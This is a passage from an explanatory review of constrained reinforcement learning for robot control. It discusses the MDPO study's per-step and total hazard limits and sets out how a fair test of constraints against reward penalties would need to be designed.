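In *MDPO*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot hands and arms on five tasks, with limits on both total hazard and hazard at single moments. The hazards included unsafe joint angles and finger positions. The study did not constrain smoothness or include it in the comparison.

The method first updates the policy to do the task better, then corrects it to reduce constraint violations while changing it as little as possible. To limit the cost at every moment, it tracks the highest cost so far in each episode and treats any increase in that maximum as a second cost. These increases add up to the episode's highest cost, so limiting their sum limits the cost at every moment.

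A strict enough per-step limit makes the limit on the discounted total unnecessary. If the cost never exceeds $\bar D$ at any step, its discounted total can't exceed $\bar D/(1-\gamma)$. Zhou and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.998 and limited the total to 35, so a per-step limit of 0.07 would have kept the total within that limit. They set the per-step limit to 1, and the robot needed both limits.

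On two of the tasks, the limits were removed one at a time. With only the limit on the total, the hand kept its total cost under control but generally broke the per-step limit more often. With only the per-step limit, violations fell but the hand learned more slowly and less steadily. If the same holds for smoothness, an engineer might limit average acceleration to control vibration and peak acceleration to protect the gears. The per-step limit was not absolute, because training applied it to the 95th percentile of the episodes' worst costs, so the worst one in twenty episodes had little influence.

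Zhou and colleagues trained with three random seeds and compared their method with three other constrained methods, which they had adapted to handle both limits. They did not compare it with a policy trained using ordinary reward penalties. They also demonstrated the grasping policy on a real arm and hand but reported no count of violations. The experiment supports using two limits instead of one but does not test whether limits work better than penalties.

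Engineers have used constraints alone to train a wheeled robot with telescopic legs to stand up, with multipliers balancing the constraints automatically. This design has no separate task reward, so it can't show how much task reward is lost when motion is smoother.

### What a fair test would need

The simplest improvement to the DeCap experiment would be to train the policy it left out, one with separate penalty weights for arms and legs. If that policy moved its arms as smoothly as DeCap at the same task return, the smoothness would be due to treating the arms separately. Otherwise, the case for limits would be much stronger.

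Policies should be compared at equal task return because small differences in return can correspond to large differences in smoothness. Going from the lighter penalty to the fuller one lowered the G1's return by 3.0 points and its arms' action rate from 4.57 to 1.72, or by 0.95 per point of return. DeCap's return was another 1.0 point lower. If a heavier penalty continued this linear trend, its action rate at DeCap's return would be about 0.75, close to DeCap's 0.65. This estimate is certainly too optimistic, since each further gain in smoothness usually reduces return more than the last, but two penalty policies are too few to show by how much. A fair test would train policies at several penalty weights and several constraint limits, plot action rate against task return for both methods, and compare the curves at equal returns.

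Each method should also get the same amount of tuning, including the runs used to choose the limits. Panchal and colleagues report five versions of DeCap's barrier but only one of the fuller penalty. Earlier comparisons have similar gaps. Kim and colleagues left the twelve weights unchanged when they switched robots, and Kiemel and Kröger started the speed penalty at half the speed limit. Lee and colleagues set a better example by reporting every attempt they made with each method, including the failures.

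Finally, the people who tune each method should want it to perform well. In most of these papers, the developers of a new method also set up its competitors, and the same method's results can differ greatly depending on who sets it up.

| Method | In its developers' own tests | In a competing team's tests |
|---|---|---|
| N-P3O | Fewest violations among the methods that kept a high reward | Over the torque limit 8% of the time, against 0.5% for CaT |
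| CaT | Over the torque limit 0.5% of the time | Leg acceleration 53% higher than with an ordinary penalty |
| Log barrier with adaptive limits | Met every limit on seven simulated robots | Leg acceleration more than twice as high as with an ordinary penalty |

The robots and tasks differed, so poor tuning can't explain the whole contrast. A shared benchmark could reduce the problem if each group submitted its own best policy and a separate team ran the tests. That team would have to record the robot's actual walking speed as well as the commanded speed, because a policy that lags behind its command will move more smoothly whatever method trained it. The team would also need to report peaks as well as averages.
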